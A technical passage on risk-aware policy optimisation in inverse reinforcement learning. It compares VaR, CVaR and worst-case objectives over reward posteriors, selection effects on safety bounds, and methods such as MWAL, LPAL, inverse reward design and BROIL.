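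If an objective to be maximised is concave, a blend of two policies never scores below the matching weighted average of their scores. VaR is not concave. (Papers usually call it non-convex, which describes the same problem with the sign reversed for minimisation.) If an algorithm starts on the gravel and shifts 1% of its probability to the grass, its VaR drops from −2 to −2.4. An algorithm that moves in small steps and accepts only improvements therefore stays on the gravel and never finds the better route.

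With 100 sampled rewards and α = 0.95, a policy may do arbitrarily badly under any five of them. Once the five to ignore are fixed, a linear program can find the policy that maximises the worst return over the other 95. But there are about 75 million ways to choose five samples from 100, and about 10¹⁷¹ ways to choose 100 from 2,000.

Delage and Mannor proved that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. According to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the problem is NP-hard even when the transitions are known and only the rewards are uncertain, as in imitation learning. Chen and Bowling (2012), in *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization*, add that it remains hard even when the number of time steps is small and fixed. These results concern the worst case,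 and particular instances may still be easy.

Meraklı and Küçükyavuz (2019), in *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, look for exact solutions with integer programming, which allows some variables to take only whole values. For uncertain rewards alone, the idea reduces to this:

maximise y, subject to wᵢ·Φ(π) + M·zᵢ ≥ y for every sample i, and z₁ + … + z_N ≤ (1−α)N

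Each zᵢ is 0 or 1, and M is a number large enough that setting zᵢ to 1 waives the requirement for sample i. A solver can rule out many combinations without trying them, but its running time may still grow exponentially. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz consider a harder version where both costs and transitions are uncertain, and add heuristics to their exact formulation. Steimle et al. (2021), in *Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models*, report that exact methods of this kind had so far handled only small decision processes.

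### Cases that a computer can solve

Delage and Mannor also found a tractable case with uncertain rewards. If the reward weights follow a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the return of a policy is normally distributed too, and its VaR is

μ·Φ(π) − z·√( Φ(π)ᵀ Σ Φ(π) )

where z is 1.645 for α = 0.95. The square root is the standard deviation of the return across the posterior. For any α of at least one half this objective is concave, and maximising it is a second-order cone program, a standard type of convex problem with efficient solvers.

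Blending policies now helps. Suppose the returns of the two shortcuts are independent and normally distributed across the posterior, each with mean −1 and standard deviation 4. Each shortcut then has a VaR of about −7.6. The coin toss between the shortcuts has the same mean but a standard deviation of 2.8, so its VaR is about −5.7.

A reward posterior learned from demonstrations need not be normal. The posterior for the left-or-right agent has two separate peaks, and Brown's weights cannot be normally distributed because their absolute values must sum to one. In addition, the formula applies to returns, not to policy loss. The loss includes the best possible return under each reward, which is a maximum over policies and is generally not normally distributed even if the weights are.

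Nguyen, Lisser and Singh (2022) drop the normality assumption in *Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes*. They require the bound to hold for every reward distribution with a given mean and covariance, and show that the problem is still a second-order cone program, with a larger multiplier in place of z. The one-sided Chebyshev inequality gives a multiplier of √(0.95/0.05), or about 4.36, at 95%. For the original shortcut, which has a mean return of −3.6 and a standard deviation of 7.8, the lower bound is about −37.8, although the actual VaR is −2. An agent that maximised this bound would take the detour, which returns −4 under every reward. The method gives up a lot of precision to get a problem that a computer can solve, but in this case the pessimistic bound also reflects the danger that VaR misses.

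Uncertain transitions lead to similar compromises. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* replaces the percentile with the worst case over a set of plausible transition models. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example of how conservative this can be. The only action has three possible outcomes, with rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1 and uncertain probabilities. From the distribution in the example, one can calculate that the return exceeds about 0.15 with 80% probability, but the worst case over the plausible set is only 0.025.

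Chen and Bowling change the objective from a single percentile to an average over many of the worst percentiles, and they can approximate the best policy efficiently. Conditional value at risk, which Brown later adopted, belongs to the same family of objectives.

*Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) presents an efficient method for finding a globally optimal VaR policy. This does not contradict the hardness result, because the paper's VaR describes how much the rewards vary as the policy runs, not uncertainty about what the demonstrator wants.

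### Hill climbing on the bound

Brown and Niekum did not try to solve the problem exactly. They used a simple navigation task with white and red cells and a goal in the centre. A single demonstration showed that the demonstrator liked red less than white, but not how much less. The agent also had to reach the goal from a second starting cell that the demonstration did not cover.

The search begins with the policy that is best for the most likely reward. In each round, it tries every way of changing the action in one state and computes the 0.99-VaR of each resulting policy's loss. It then makes the change that lowers the VaR most, and stops when no such change lowers it. The initial policy treated red as only slightly worse than white. The final policy avoided red, which protects the agent against rewards under which red is much worse.

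Each round takes little computation, because the algorithm can reuse the sampled rewards and needs only new feature counts. On a grid of 81 cells with four actions, a round would compare 243 neighbouring policies. Such a grid has about 6 × 10⁴⁸ deterministic policies, so the search examines a tiny fraction of them. The search always ends, because every step lowers the VaR and there are finitely many policies. But it guarantees only that the final policy is at least as good as its immediate neighbours.

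The search can miss a better policy that is two changes away. Suppose a safe detour requires the robot to turn left in one cell and right in the next, but either change alone sends it into a wall. The search rejects each change and never finds the detour. It also does not include randomised policies, so it cannot find the coin toss that halves the left-or-right agent's worst loss.

For more complex policies, Brown and Niekum suggest estimating the gradient of the VaR with respect to the policy's parameters. Gradient methods can adjust probabilities gradually, so they could find the coin toss, but they can still get stuck on the gravel in the earlier example. The gradient also depends on which sampled reward is at the chosen position in the sorted list, and a small change in the policy may put a different reward there.

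If the search gets stuck, the agent may conclude that no acceptable policy exists when one does. It can still avoid deploying an unsafe policy, as long as the bound on the policy the search returns is valid.

### How choosing a policy can invalidate its bound

Suppose 20 policies are all barely unsafe, and each is tested independently with a 5% chance of wrongly passing. The probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, so an engineer who deploys whichever policy passes will deploy an unsafe one 64% of the time. With 100 such policies, the figure is 99.4%. This is a selection effect, a bias that comes from choosing a policy because its estimated safety looks good. Statisticians call the general problem multiple comparisons.

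The standard correction divides the permitted chance of failure δ by the number of policies K. The probability that at least one of K tests fails is at most the sum of their separate failure probabilities, whether or not the tests are independent. If each test measures a cost between 0 and 1 on n independent samples, Hoeffding's inequality then gives, with probability at least 1−δ and for all K policies at once,

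true average cost ≤ sample average + √( ln(K/δ) / (2n) )

With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin grows as follows:

| Policies compared | Margin |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.039 |
| 20 | 0.055 |
| 1,000 | 0.070 |
| All deterministic policies on an 81-cell grid with four actions | 0.240 |

The margin grows slowly with the number of policies, K, because K appears inside a logarithm. If 1,000 samples give a certain margin for one policy, about 3,300 samples give the same margin for 1,000 policies at once. But a margin of 0.24 is too large if the tolerable cost is 0.05. A policy with continuous parameters, such as a neural network, belongs to an infinite family, so counting policies no longer gives a finite margin.

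Syed and Schapire's guarantee needs no separate correction for each policy, because their algorithm estimates only the demonstrator's feature counts and uses the same estimates for every policy it considers. The term ln(2k/δ) in their formula accounts for errors in either direction on k features, and it does not grow with the number of policies searched. The guarantee therefore applies to the learned policy itself, though it requires the large number of demonstrations described earlier.

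Selection also distorts estimates when there is no pass mark. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that a decision-maker who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect a lower value than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased, because the chosen option tends to be one whose value was overestimated. If three policies are equally good and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. With 20 policies, the average error rises to 1.87.

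### Bayesian probabilities and selection

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to use Bayesian estimates, which pull noisy measurements towards the prior mean. If the prior and the error model are right, the option with the highest posterior mean is, on average, as good as estimated.

The same reasoning applies to safety probabilities. Suppose the agent can calculate the exact posterior probability that a policy loses more than ε, and it searches a billion policies for one where this probability is at most δ. Its choice depends only on the demonstrations D, which the posterior already takes into account. Knowing which policy won the search therefore reveals nothing more about the reward, and

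Pr[ L(π̂(D), R) > ε | D ] ≤ δ

holds without any correction for the size of the search. This does not mean that all the policies with acceptable probabilities are safe at once. Different rewards may make different policies unsafe, and it may be nearly certain that at least one of them is. The guarantee needs only the chosen policy to be safe.

This may seem to conflict with the figure of 64%, but that calculation assumed that every candidate was unsafe. Suppose instead that half of all candidates are unsafe, independently of each other, and that the test passes 5% of unsafe policies and 90% of safe ones. A policy that passes is then unsafe with probability

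0.5 × 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 5.3%

This is true however many policies the engineer tests, provided that she picks at random from those that pass. But if 99% of the candidates are unsafe, the probability is 85%, and an engineer who believed the first figure would be badly overconfident. The frequentist correction does not depend on what share of the candidates are unsafe, but it requires a wider margin. The Bayesian argument avoids this wider margin, but it fails if the prior or the model of the demonstrator is wrong, and an optimiser may then favour the policies whose risks the model underestimates.

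### Why the search needs fresh samples

In practice, the agent has only a finite list of rewards sampled from the posterior, so an optimiser can find a policy that scores well just because of which rewards were sampled. Optimising on samples instead of the full distribution is called sample average approximation, and Brown and colleagues use it in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*.

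Its optimistic bias shows in the left-or-right agent, whose true average return is 5 whatever it does. With a single sampled reward, the best policy on the sample seems to earn 10. With three samples, the agent picks the direction that the majority favours and seems to earn 7.5 on average. With 100 samples, the apparent average is 5.4. The bias shrinks as the sample grows, but on average the best score on the sample is never below the true optimum. This is because the optimiser could always choose the truly best policy, whose score on the sample is unbiased, and it picks a policy that scores at least as well.

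The effect on a VaR bound can be much worse. Suppose there are 1,000 shortcuts, each of which loses 40 under a tenth of the posterior and nothing under the rest, and the bad rewards for each shortcut are independent of those for the others. The 0.95-VaR of every shortcut's loss is 40. The agent draws 59 independent rewards, the smallest number for which the largest sampled loss is a 95% confidence bound on the 0.95-VaR. For a shortcut picked in advance, the probability that none of the 59 samples is a bad reward is only 0.2%. But the probability that this happens for at least one of the 1,000 shortcuts is 86%. If there is one, an agent that minimises its bound will choose it and report a bound of 0.

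The agent can fix this by drawing 59 new rewards from the same posterior after it has chosen a policy. The new samples are independent of that choice, so the probability that they all miss the danger is again 0.2%, and the agent almost always discovers that the shortcut can lose 40. Alternatively, it can correct for the search by using more samples from the start. Dividing δ by 1,000 raises the required number of samples from 59 to 194. Covering every deterministic policy on the 81-cell grid would take 2,248.

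Brown and Niekum do not describe redrawing the reward samples in their hill climbing, and they report no bound for its final policy. In their grid-world settings, the bound is the second-largest sampled loss, so a search that lowers it can ignore one sampled reward completely and adapt to the few others that give the largest losses. A valid bound for the final policy would require evaluating that policy again on new samples.

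Drawing new posterior samples takes more computation but no new demonstrations. The extra computation is trivial for Bayesian REX but matters more for methods that solve the decision process again for every proposal. The new samples should come from a separate Markov chain with a different starting point, because the old chain, if continued, may keep missing the same region of plausible rewards. Tests on real data also need fresh samples, but each one may require another run of the robot.

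If the new bound is above ε and the engineer resumes the search, she needs a fresh batch of samples for each policy she tests, because reusing a batch makes it part of the search. She also has to divide δ among the attempts, because each one is another chance for an unsafe policy to pass. If δ is 0.05, she can allow 0.025 for the first attempt, 0.0125 for the second, and half the previous amount for each later one. The total then stays below 0.05 however many attempts she makes.

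## Optimising for the worst reward the demonstrations allow

An agent can avoid the difficulties of percentiles by dropping the probabilities over rewards. It starts from a set of rewards it considers possible and looks for the policy that does best under the worst reward in that set. The resulting policy has a high-confidence guarantee in the environment where the demonstrations took place. The drawback is that a very unlikely reward has as much influence as a very likely one.

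### A game against the reward function

Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, set the problem up as a game. The learner picks a policy π, an imaginary adversary picks the reward weights w, and the learner's score is the amount by which π beats the demonstrator under those weights. The best score that the learner can secure is

v∗ = max over π of min over w of w·( Φ(π) − Φ(demonstrator) )

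This number is never negative, because the learner can choose the demonstrator's own policy, which scores zero under every reward. The best policy therefore matches or beats the demonstrator whatever the true weights are. To find it, the learner needs to know the demonstrator's feature counts but not the demonstrator's policy or reward.

How much the learner can improve on the demonstrator depends on what the learner knows about the features. Suppose there are two features, and a policy exceeds the demonstrator's count by 2 on one and by 1 on the other. If more of each feature is known to be good, the policy gains at least 1 under every reward whose weights sum to one. If the first feature might be bad, the adversary can give it a weight of −1, and the policy loses 2. When the signs of all the weights are unknown, the learner can rule out a loss only by matching every count, so v∗ is zero.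 Syed and Schapire assume known signs, but they can represent an unknown sign by adding a negated copy of the feature.

Their algorithm, MWAL, plays the game over many rounds. It starts with equal weights on all features and computes the best policy for those weights. It then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy did poorly compared with the demonstrator, and repeats. Finally, it returns a mixture, which picks one of the computed policies at random at the start of each run and follows it throughout. If most of these policies did badly under some reward, that reward would have gained weight, and the later policies would have adapted to it. The number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. For eight features, γ = 0.9 and a tolerated loss of 1, their theorem requires about 8,400 rounds.

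Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, replace the rounds with a single linear program, LPAL. Its variables are x(s, a), the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s, and B, the smallest advantage over the demonstrator on any feature:

maximise B, subject to

- B ≤ Σ x(s, a)·φᵢ(s) − Φᵢ(demonstrator), for every feature i
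- Σ_a x(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ x(s′, a′)·P(s | s′, a′), for every state s
- x(s, a) ≥ 0

The first condition needs only one line per feature because the adversary does best by putting all the weight on the learner's worst feature. The second makes the visits consistent with the environment by requiring the visits to each state to equal the probability p₀(s) of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from other states. Dividing x(s, a) by the total for its state gives the policy. On a grid of 48×48 cells with 2,304 features, LPAL took 11 seconds, while the fastest version of MWAL took about 19 minutes.

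Both papers tested the game on a simulated highway, with features for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and driving fast. One of Syed and Schapire's demonstrators drove slowly and tried to hit other cars, causing 2.23 collisions per second. Abbeel and Ng's feature-matching algorithm reproduced this behaviour, but MWAL drove at medium speed with no collisions. MWAL produced the same results on all three measures without a demonstrator, so the improvement came from the known signs of the features, not the demonstrations.

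LPAL has the same theoretical guarantee as MWAL but improves less on a poor demonstrator. With a fast but careless demonstrator and randomly drawn true rewards, the average return was 8.25 for the demonstrator, 8.84 for LPAL and 9.83 for MWAL. Syed and colleagues explain that when several policies beat the demonstrator, LPAL does not choose well among them.

### A guarantee that survives the search

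In practice, the learner has only recordings, so it replaces the demonstrator's true feature counts with their average over the recordings, Φ̂. Suppose that every estimated count is within ε of the truth, and that the absolute values of the reward weights sum to one. Using Φ̂ in place of the true counts then changes the demonstrator's return by at most ε under any reward. The guarantee follows in two steps:

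1. Measured against Φ̂, the demonstrator's own policy scores at least −ε under every reward. The learned policy π̂ has the highest worst-case score of any policy, so it scores at least −ε too.
2. Measured against the true counts, the score of π̂ can be lower by at most another ε.

Hence, for every reward in the class,

V(π̂, R) ≥ V(demonstrator, R) − 2ε

The remaining task is to find ε. If each feature lies between 0 and 1, its discounted count in one recording lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ). Hoeffding's inequality, applied to k features and m independent recordings, gives with probability at least 1−δ

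ε = 1/(1−γ) · √( ln(2k/δ) / (2m) )

With eight features, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 demonstrations, ε is about 0.54. The learned policy's return is therefore at most 1.07 below the demonstrator's, on a scale where no return exceeds 10. With ten demonstrations the limit would be 10.7, which is too large to guarantee anything. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 1 takes about 1,150 demonstrations, and a gap of at most 0.1 takes a hundred times as many. The earlier figure of about 10,400, from Syed and Schapire's formula, is higher because that formula covers features from −1 to 1 and includes the error from stopping MWAL after a finite number of rounds.

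The probability is over the draw of the demonstrations. The guarantee can fail only if some estimated count is off by more than ε, and whether that happens does not depend on any policy. So the margin does not grow with the number of policies searched, and the engineer needs no new data after the search.

When the signs of the weights are unknown, LPAL minimises the largest difference between the policy's feature counts and the demonstrator's. This is the worst-case feature-count bound that Brown and Niekum used as a baseline for evaluating policies. Their VaR bound is much tighter for a given policy but, unlike the worst-case bound, it is hard to minimise and can become invalid after a search over policies.

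The guarantee bounds how far the learner falls short of the demonstrator, but policy loss is measured against the best policy. If the demonstrator falls short of the best policy by at most η, the policy loss is at most η + 2ε. When the demonstrator is near-optimal, an engineer can therefore choose a tolerable loss and a permitted chance of exceeding it, then calculate how many demonstrations are needed to learn a policy that meets both requirements. This is the learning task defined in the first section, with the probability taken over the data.

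The guarantee also requires the learner to be able to follow the demonstrator's policy. A robot without a sense of touch may have no policy that matches the feature counts of a nurse who adjusts her grip by feel. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets up the same game with causal models of the environment and concludes that the solution matches the demonstrator if the worst-case gap between them is zero. When the transition probabilities are unknown, Syed and Schapire suggest estimating them from the demonstrations and treating every rarely observed action as leading to a dead end. This keeps the learner close to the demonstrated behaviour but requires many more demonstrations.

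*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how to solve a related min-max problem efficiently by treating it as repeated play between a reward player and a policy player. Each player's regret is the total it loses by not having used its best fixed choice from the start. If both regrets grow only with the square root of the number of rounds, the average error per round shrinks towards zero. The policy player can use an approximate solution in each round.

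### Using the demonstrations to narrow the set of rewards

A learner in a new environment may be unable to match the demonstrator's recorded feature counts, and then it can't use them as a benchmark. But the demonstrations still limit what the reward could be. *Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) keeps every set of reward weights under which the demonstrator's return in the original environment was within a chosen tolerance of the best possible. It then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case return across these rewards in the new environment. The method requires both environments to share the same features.

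Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference from LPAL with two routes. The demonstrator takes the top route, which returns 100 under one reward and 70 under another, while the bottom route returns 90 under both. LPAL stays on the top route, because the bottom one would return 10 less than the demonstrator's under the first reward. Their method takes the bottom route, because its worst return is 90, compared with 70 for the top route. An agent that minimised its worst policy loss would take the bottom route two thirds of the time and the top route otherwise, which limits its average loss to about 6.7 under either reward.

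The set of consistent rewards has one constraint for every possible policy, which is too many to list. But a computer can check any proposed weights by finding the best policy for them. If that policy beats the demonstrator by more than the tolerance, the weights are inconsistent, and the comparison gives a constraint that rules them out. Huang and colleagues prove that this check is enough to find the exact answer in polynomial time, provided that the decision process can be solved in polynomial time. For their experiments, they use a faster approximate method in which the learner and the adversary each respond to the other's past choices plus random noise. The high-probability statement in their theorem is about this noise and does not cover errors in the demonstrator's feature counts, which the method treats as known.

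In the first experiment, a demonstrator crossed a 10×10 grid with four types of terrain, and the agent then had to cross a 50×50 grid that also contained a fifth type. Across 100 runs, the agent avoided the fifth type completely and otherwise favoured the same terrain as the demonstrator. A baseline agent that gave the fifth type a random penalty sometimes walked through it. When 10% of moves went in a random direction, the cautious agent kept further away from the unknown terrain but occasionally ended up on it.

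The result depends on the lowest weight the researchers allow for a feature that doesn't appear in the demonstrations. No demonstration constrains the weight of the fifth terrain, so the adversary sets it to the lowest permitted value. A narrower range of permitted weights would make the agent less cautious.

In another experiment, this caution led the agent to miss a reward. A cart had to balance a pole on a track with a blue block to the left and a yellow block to the right, and the agent did not know what passing either block would do. One demonstrator had practised with only the blue block and moved away from it. The agent that learned from this demonstrator avoided both blocks, although the yellow one gave a reward of +2 per step. After the researchers added a second demonstrator, who had practised with only the yellow block and moved towards it, the agent went further right.

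### Taking the worst of the sampled rewards

An agent can also take the worst case over samples from a posterior. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from a reward function written by an engineer instead of from demonstrations. It treats this function as evidence about what the engineer wants, because the function probably leads to good behaviour in the environments she had in mind. If none of those environments contained lava, rewards that punish lava fit the evidence as well as rewards that ignore lava. The agent samples rewards from the resulting posterior and plans the trajectory with the best worst-case reward across the samples.

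They tested the idea in a simulated world whose training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while 5% of each test map was lava. An agent that took the written reward literally often drove through the lava. The cautious agent largely avoided it, both when its features identified each terrain type and when it received 50 raw measurements per cell with no indicator for lava. Both agents did worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target. The classifier could mistake lava for a target, which misled the literal agent. The cautious agent faced a harder inference because the labels are a non-linear function of the measurements.

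Worst-case planning needs a reference point. Suppose that action A is worth 3 under one reward and −1 under another, and action B is worth 0 and 1. If the reference is B, A's worst case is −2 and the agent prefers B, but if the reference is A, B's worst case is −3 and the agent prefers A. Ranking the actions by their average reward would not depend on the reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points, and the feature counts from the training environment worked best. LPAL makes a similar choice by using the demonstrator's feature counts.

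They also found it more reliable to take the worst reward separately at each step than once for the whole trajectory. A finite sample may contain no single reward that penalises every kind of dangerous terrain. Choosing separately lets the agent use the worst reward from a different sample at each step, but the combination it plans against may match no plausible reward. They do not give a confidence bound for the chosen trajectory, and one computed from the same samples would suffer from the selection effect.

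### How much caution is too much

Brown and Niekum objected in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the worst reward may be extremely unlikely given the demonstrations. In the earlier example of the detour and the shortcut, an agent that maximises its worst return takes the detour. It would do the same if the bad rewards held only a millionth of the posterior instead of 4%, even though the shortcut would then return −2.00004 on average and the detour −4. VaR has the opposite problem, since it ignores a catastrophe that is rare enough.

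Whether this caution is a drawback depends on the stakes. Brown and colleagues contrast a self-driving car that detects an unfamiliar object on the road with a vacuuming robot that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern. The car should slow down or change lanes, but the robot has much less reason to avoid the pattern and leave part of the floor dirty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their agent also avoids good surprises, such as "a giant pot of gold".

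Brown and colleagues count both LPAL and Huang and colleagues' method as overly cautious, but the criticism applies to them differently. LPAL takes the detour if the demonstrator does. It also follows the demonstrator onto the shortcut if the signs of the weights are unknown, because any departure from the demonstrator's feature counts could be a loss. LPAL is cautious about departing from the demonstrator, so it won't stop at every unfamiliar floor that the demonstrator crosses. Huang and colleagues' agent, in a new environment, may take a long route to avoid something harmless.

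One response is to make the set of rewards smaller, for example by using known signs or a second demonstrator. A learner with a posterior can also use a set that holds 95% of the probability. If a policy's worst loss within this set is at most ε, then its loss is at most ε with posterior probability of at least 95%. But the agent will take the shortcut if the chosen set leaves out the 4% of rewards that strongly punish it, and the detour if the set includes them.

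The demonstrations may still leave too many possible rewards for any policy to do well under all of them. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, compute the smallest worst-case loss that any policy can achieve over the remaining rewards. For the agent that doesn't know whether turning left or turning right earns 10, this loss is 5, which it achieves by tossing a coin. If the tolerable loss is 1, the agent can conclude that no policy guarantees a loss that small and that it needs more feedback.

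This measure can be hard to compute. The adversary in LPAL maximises a linear function of the weights, but policy loss also includes the best possible return under each reward, which makes it convex. Maximising a convex function over a large set is generally hard, but with a short list of candidate rewards, one can compute the best return for each in advance. Lazzati and Metelli's efficient algorithm solves a simpler problem, estimating how strongly someone prefers one given policy to another.

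In the later paper *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) plan for the average of the rewards that fit the demonstrations instead of the worst one. They object that planning for the worst case can be too conservative, and that its answer depends on an arbitrary choice of which bounded set of rewards to consider. They also show that treating all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely introduces a bias, because some policies are optimal for more of these rewards than other policies are. They propose priors that correct this imbalance and derive a formula for the resulting average. Planning for one average reward is easy, but it gives up the protection against bad rewards. If the left-or-right agent gives its two rewards equal weight, both turns look equally good, so it may always turn left instead of tossing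 a coin.

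## Optimising average return and tail risk together

An agent that plans for the average reward ignores rare dangers, and one that plans for the worst reward may give up a lot to avoid something almost certainly harmless. Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL), the method that Brown and colleagues published in 2020, lets the user choose a point in between. It keeps the probabilities in the reward posterior and maximises

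λ · E[ V(π, R) ] + (1 − λ) · CVaR_α[ V(π, R) ]

The first term is the policy's average return over the posterior. The second is its conditional value at risk, the average return over the worst 1−α share of the posterior. The weight λ ranges from 0, where the agent optimises only the tail, to 1, where it plans for the average reward. Brown and colleagues keep the first term even for dangerous tasks, because an agent that optimises only for improbable rewards can become too cautious, such as a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway.

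### Why a tail average is easier to optimise than a percentile

In the earlier example, the shortcut returns −2 under 96% of the posterior and −42 under the other 4%. At α = 0.95, the −42 returns make up four fifths of the worst 5%, so the CVaR is 0.8 × (−42) + 0.2 × (−2) = −34. The VaR is −2. The detour returns −4 under every reward, so both measures are −4.

To calculate a CVaR this way, one must first know which rewards are the worst for the policy, and these change as the policy changes. BROIL uses a formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000, which doesn't need this list:

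CVaR_α[X] = max over σ of ( σ − E[ (σ − X)₊ ] / (1 − α) )

The subscript + means that negative values count as zero. The formula takes a trial threshold σ and subtracts a penalty for returns that fall short of it. At α = 0.95, the penalty is 20 times the average shortfall. For the shortcut, there is no shortfall at σ = −42, so the expression equals −42. Each increase of 1 in σ then increases the penalty by 20 × 0.04 = 0.8, so the expression rises by 0.2 per step and reaches −34 at σ = −2. Above −2, the policy falls short under every reward, and the expression drops by 19 per step. The maximum is −34, and the σ that attains it, −2, is the VaR.

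For any fixed reward, the return is linear in the policy's feature counts, so this expression is concave in the feature counts and σ together. The CVaR of a blend of two policies is therefore never below the average of their CVaRs, weighted the same way. In the earlier example, the 0.95-CVaR is −34 for the gravel route, −33.8 for the grass route and −21.9 for a fair coin toss between them. The coin toss had a VaR of −21.5, far below the −2 and −1 of the separate routes. An algorithm that moves in small steps therefore stayed on the gravel route when it maximised VaR, but when it maximises CVaR, its first step towards the grass raises the objective.

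### The linear program

BROIL uses the same variables as LPAL: x(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. It adds the threshold σ and one shortfall zᵢ for each of N sampled rewards:

maximise λ · (1/N) · Σᵢ Vᵢ + (1 − λ) · ( σ − Σᵢ zᵢ / ((1 − α)N) )

subject to

- Vᵢ = Σ x(s, a)·Rᵢ(s), for every sampled reward i
- zᵢ ≥ σ − Vᵢ and zᵢ ≥ 0, for every sampled reward i
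- LPAL's conditions that make the visits consistent with the environment

The solver makes each zᵢ as small as the conditions allow, so zᵢ equals the shortfall under reward i. (The version in the paper's appendix mistakenly adds the shortfalls instead of subtracting them, so the objective could grow without limit.) The policy follows from x(s, a) as in LPAL.

Each zᵢ is the amount by which the policy falls short under reward i, and it can be any non-negative number. The exact method for VaR in an earlier section has a similar structure, but its zᵢ is either 0 or 1, depending on whether the policy is allowed to fail under reward i, so the solver has to try combinations of rewards to ignore. That search isn't needed here, so the solver can find the exact optimum in polynomial time.

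A laptop took about two minutes on average to solve the program for a 60×60 grid, not including the time to sample the posterior. Brown and colleagues compare this with two hours for an earlier CVaR method on a grid of similar size, although that method addresses random transitions under a known reward.

### From a tail average to a high-probability guarantee

The average of the worst 5% of returns cannot be higher than the best return among them, and that return is the VaR. CVaR therefore never exceeds VaR, and for any return b,

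CVaR_α[ V(π, R) ] ≥ b implies Pr[ V(π, R) ≥ b | D ] ≥ α

The CVaR condition is easy to optimise, while directly maximising b in the probability requirement is NP-hard. An agent can therefore use the CVaR condition instead, which is stricter, so any policy that satisfies it also meets the probability requirement. The probability is over the reward posterior.

BROIL's weighted objective does not impose this condition. Suppose the agent tosses a biased coin before each trip and takes the shortcut with probability p. Its mean return is then −4 + 0.4p, and its 0.95-CVaR is −4 − 30p. The weighted objective becomes

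−4 + (30.4λ − 30)·p

This is linear in p, so the best p is 0 or 1, depending on the sign of the bracket. The agent always takes the detour if λ is below about 0.987 and always takes the shortcut if λ is above that. Its CVaR is −4 at λ = 0.98 and −34 at λ = 0.99.

A user can't predict the CVaR of −34 from the choice of λ = 0.99 alone. The weight sets the rate at which the agent will give up tail return for a higher mean, but it doesn't limit how low the tail return can go. If every return in the example were ten times as large, the same weight would lead to the same decision with a CVaR of −340. Even λ = 0 doesn't guarantee that the CVaR will meet a given threshold, because the highest available CVaR may still be below it.

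To guarantee a threshold, one can turn the CVaR term into a constraint:

maximise E[ V(π, R) ] over all policies, subject to CVaR_α[ V(π, R) ] ≥ b

This is still a linear program. If b = −10, the constraint −4 − 30p ≥ −10 allows p up to 0.2, and the agent takes the shortcut on one trip in five.

| Shortcut taken | Mean return | 0.95-CVaR | 0.95-VaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| One trip in five | −3.92 | −10 | −3.6 |
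| Always | −3.6 | −34 | −2 |

No λ makes the middle row the only optimum of the weighted objective. At one λ every p scores the same, and at any other λ the agent picks one of the extreme values of p. A user could lower λ until the CVaR is acceptable, but would then get the detour and lose the small gain in the mean.

The middle row also has a drawback. If the demonstrator strongly minds the ground, the robot would still cross it on a fifth of its trips, and each of those trips would return −42. The constraint allows this because it applies only to the policy's average return over many trips.

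The first section defined the learning task in terms of a tolerable loss ε. To make the program fit that definition, we subtract the best possible return under each sampled reward from Vᵢ, which gives the negative of the loss. The sampler has already computed these best returns, so the program stays linear. If the average loss over the worst δ fraction of the posterior is at most ε, then the loss is at most ε with posterior probability at least 1−δ.

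Brown left open whether optimising the loss would give different results from optimising the return, but it does in the two-route example. At λ = 0, BROIL never takes the shortcut, whereas an agent that minimises the CVaR of its loss takes it 5% of the time. That agent's loss is 1.9 under every reward, but would be 2 under most rewards if it always took the detour.

The stricter requirement can rule out policies that the original one would accept, so a policy that is safe with high probability may exist even when the program finds no solution. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the program finds no solution because the lowest achievable CVaR of the loss is 1.9. But always taking the shortcut meets the original requirement, since its loss is zero with posterior probability 96%. The shortcut fails the stricter requirement because its loss is 38 in the remaining 4%. Rejecting it is probably right for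 a robot that lifts patients.

All this holds for the exact posterior. In practice the program optimises on a finite sample of rewards, so the engineer still has to check the chosen policy on newly drawn rewards, for example with Brown and Niekum's VaR bound.

### Return, or return relative to the demonstrator

Brown and colleagues offer two measures of performance. The robust objective uses the policy's return, V(π, R). The baseline-regret objective uses V(π, R) − V(demonstrator, R), which is how much the policy outperforms the demonstrator under the same reward. As in LPAL, the agent estimates the demonstrator's return from the recorded feature counts.

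The two objectives can recommend opposite behaviour. Suppose a robot can reach the exit through six white cells or through two white cells and a red one, and two rewards are equally probable:

| Reward | Cost of white | Cost of red | Long white route | Short route through red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1.5 | −6 | −3.5 |
| Second | 0.1 | 3 | −0.6 | −3.2 |

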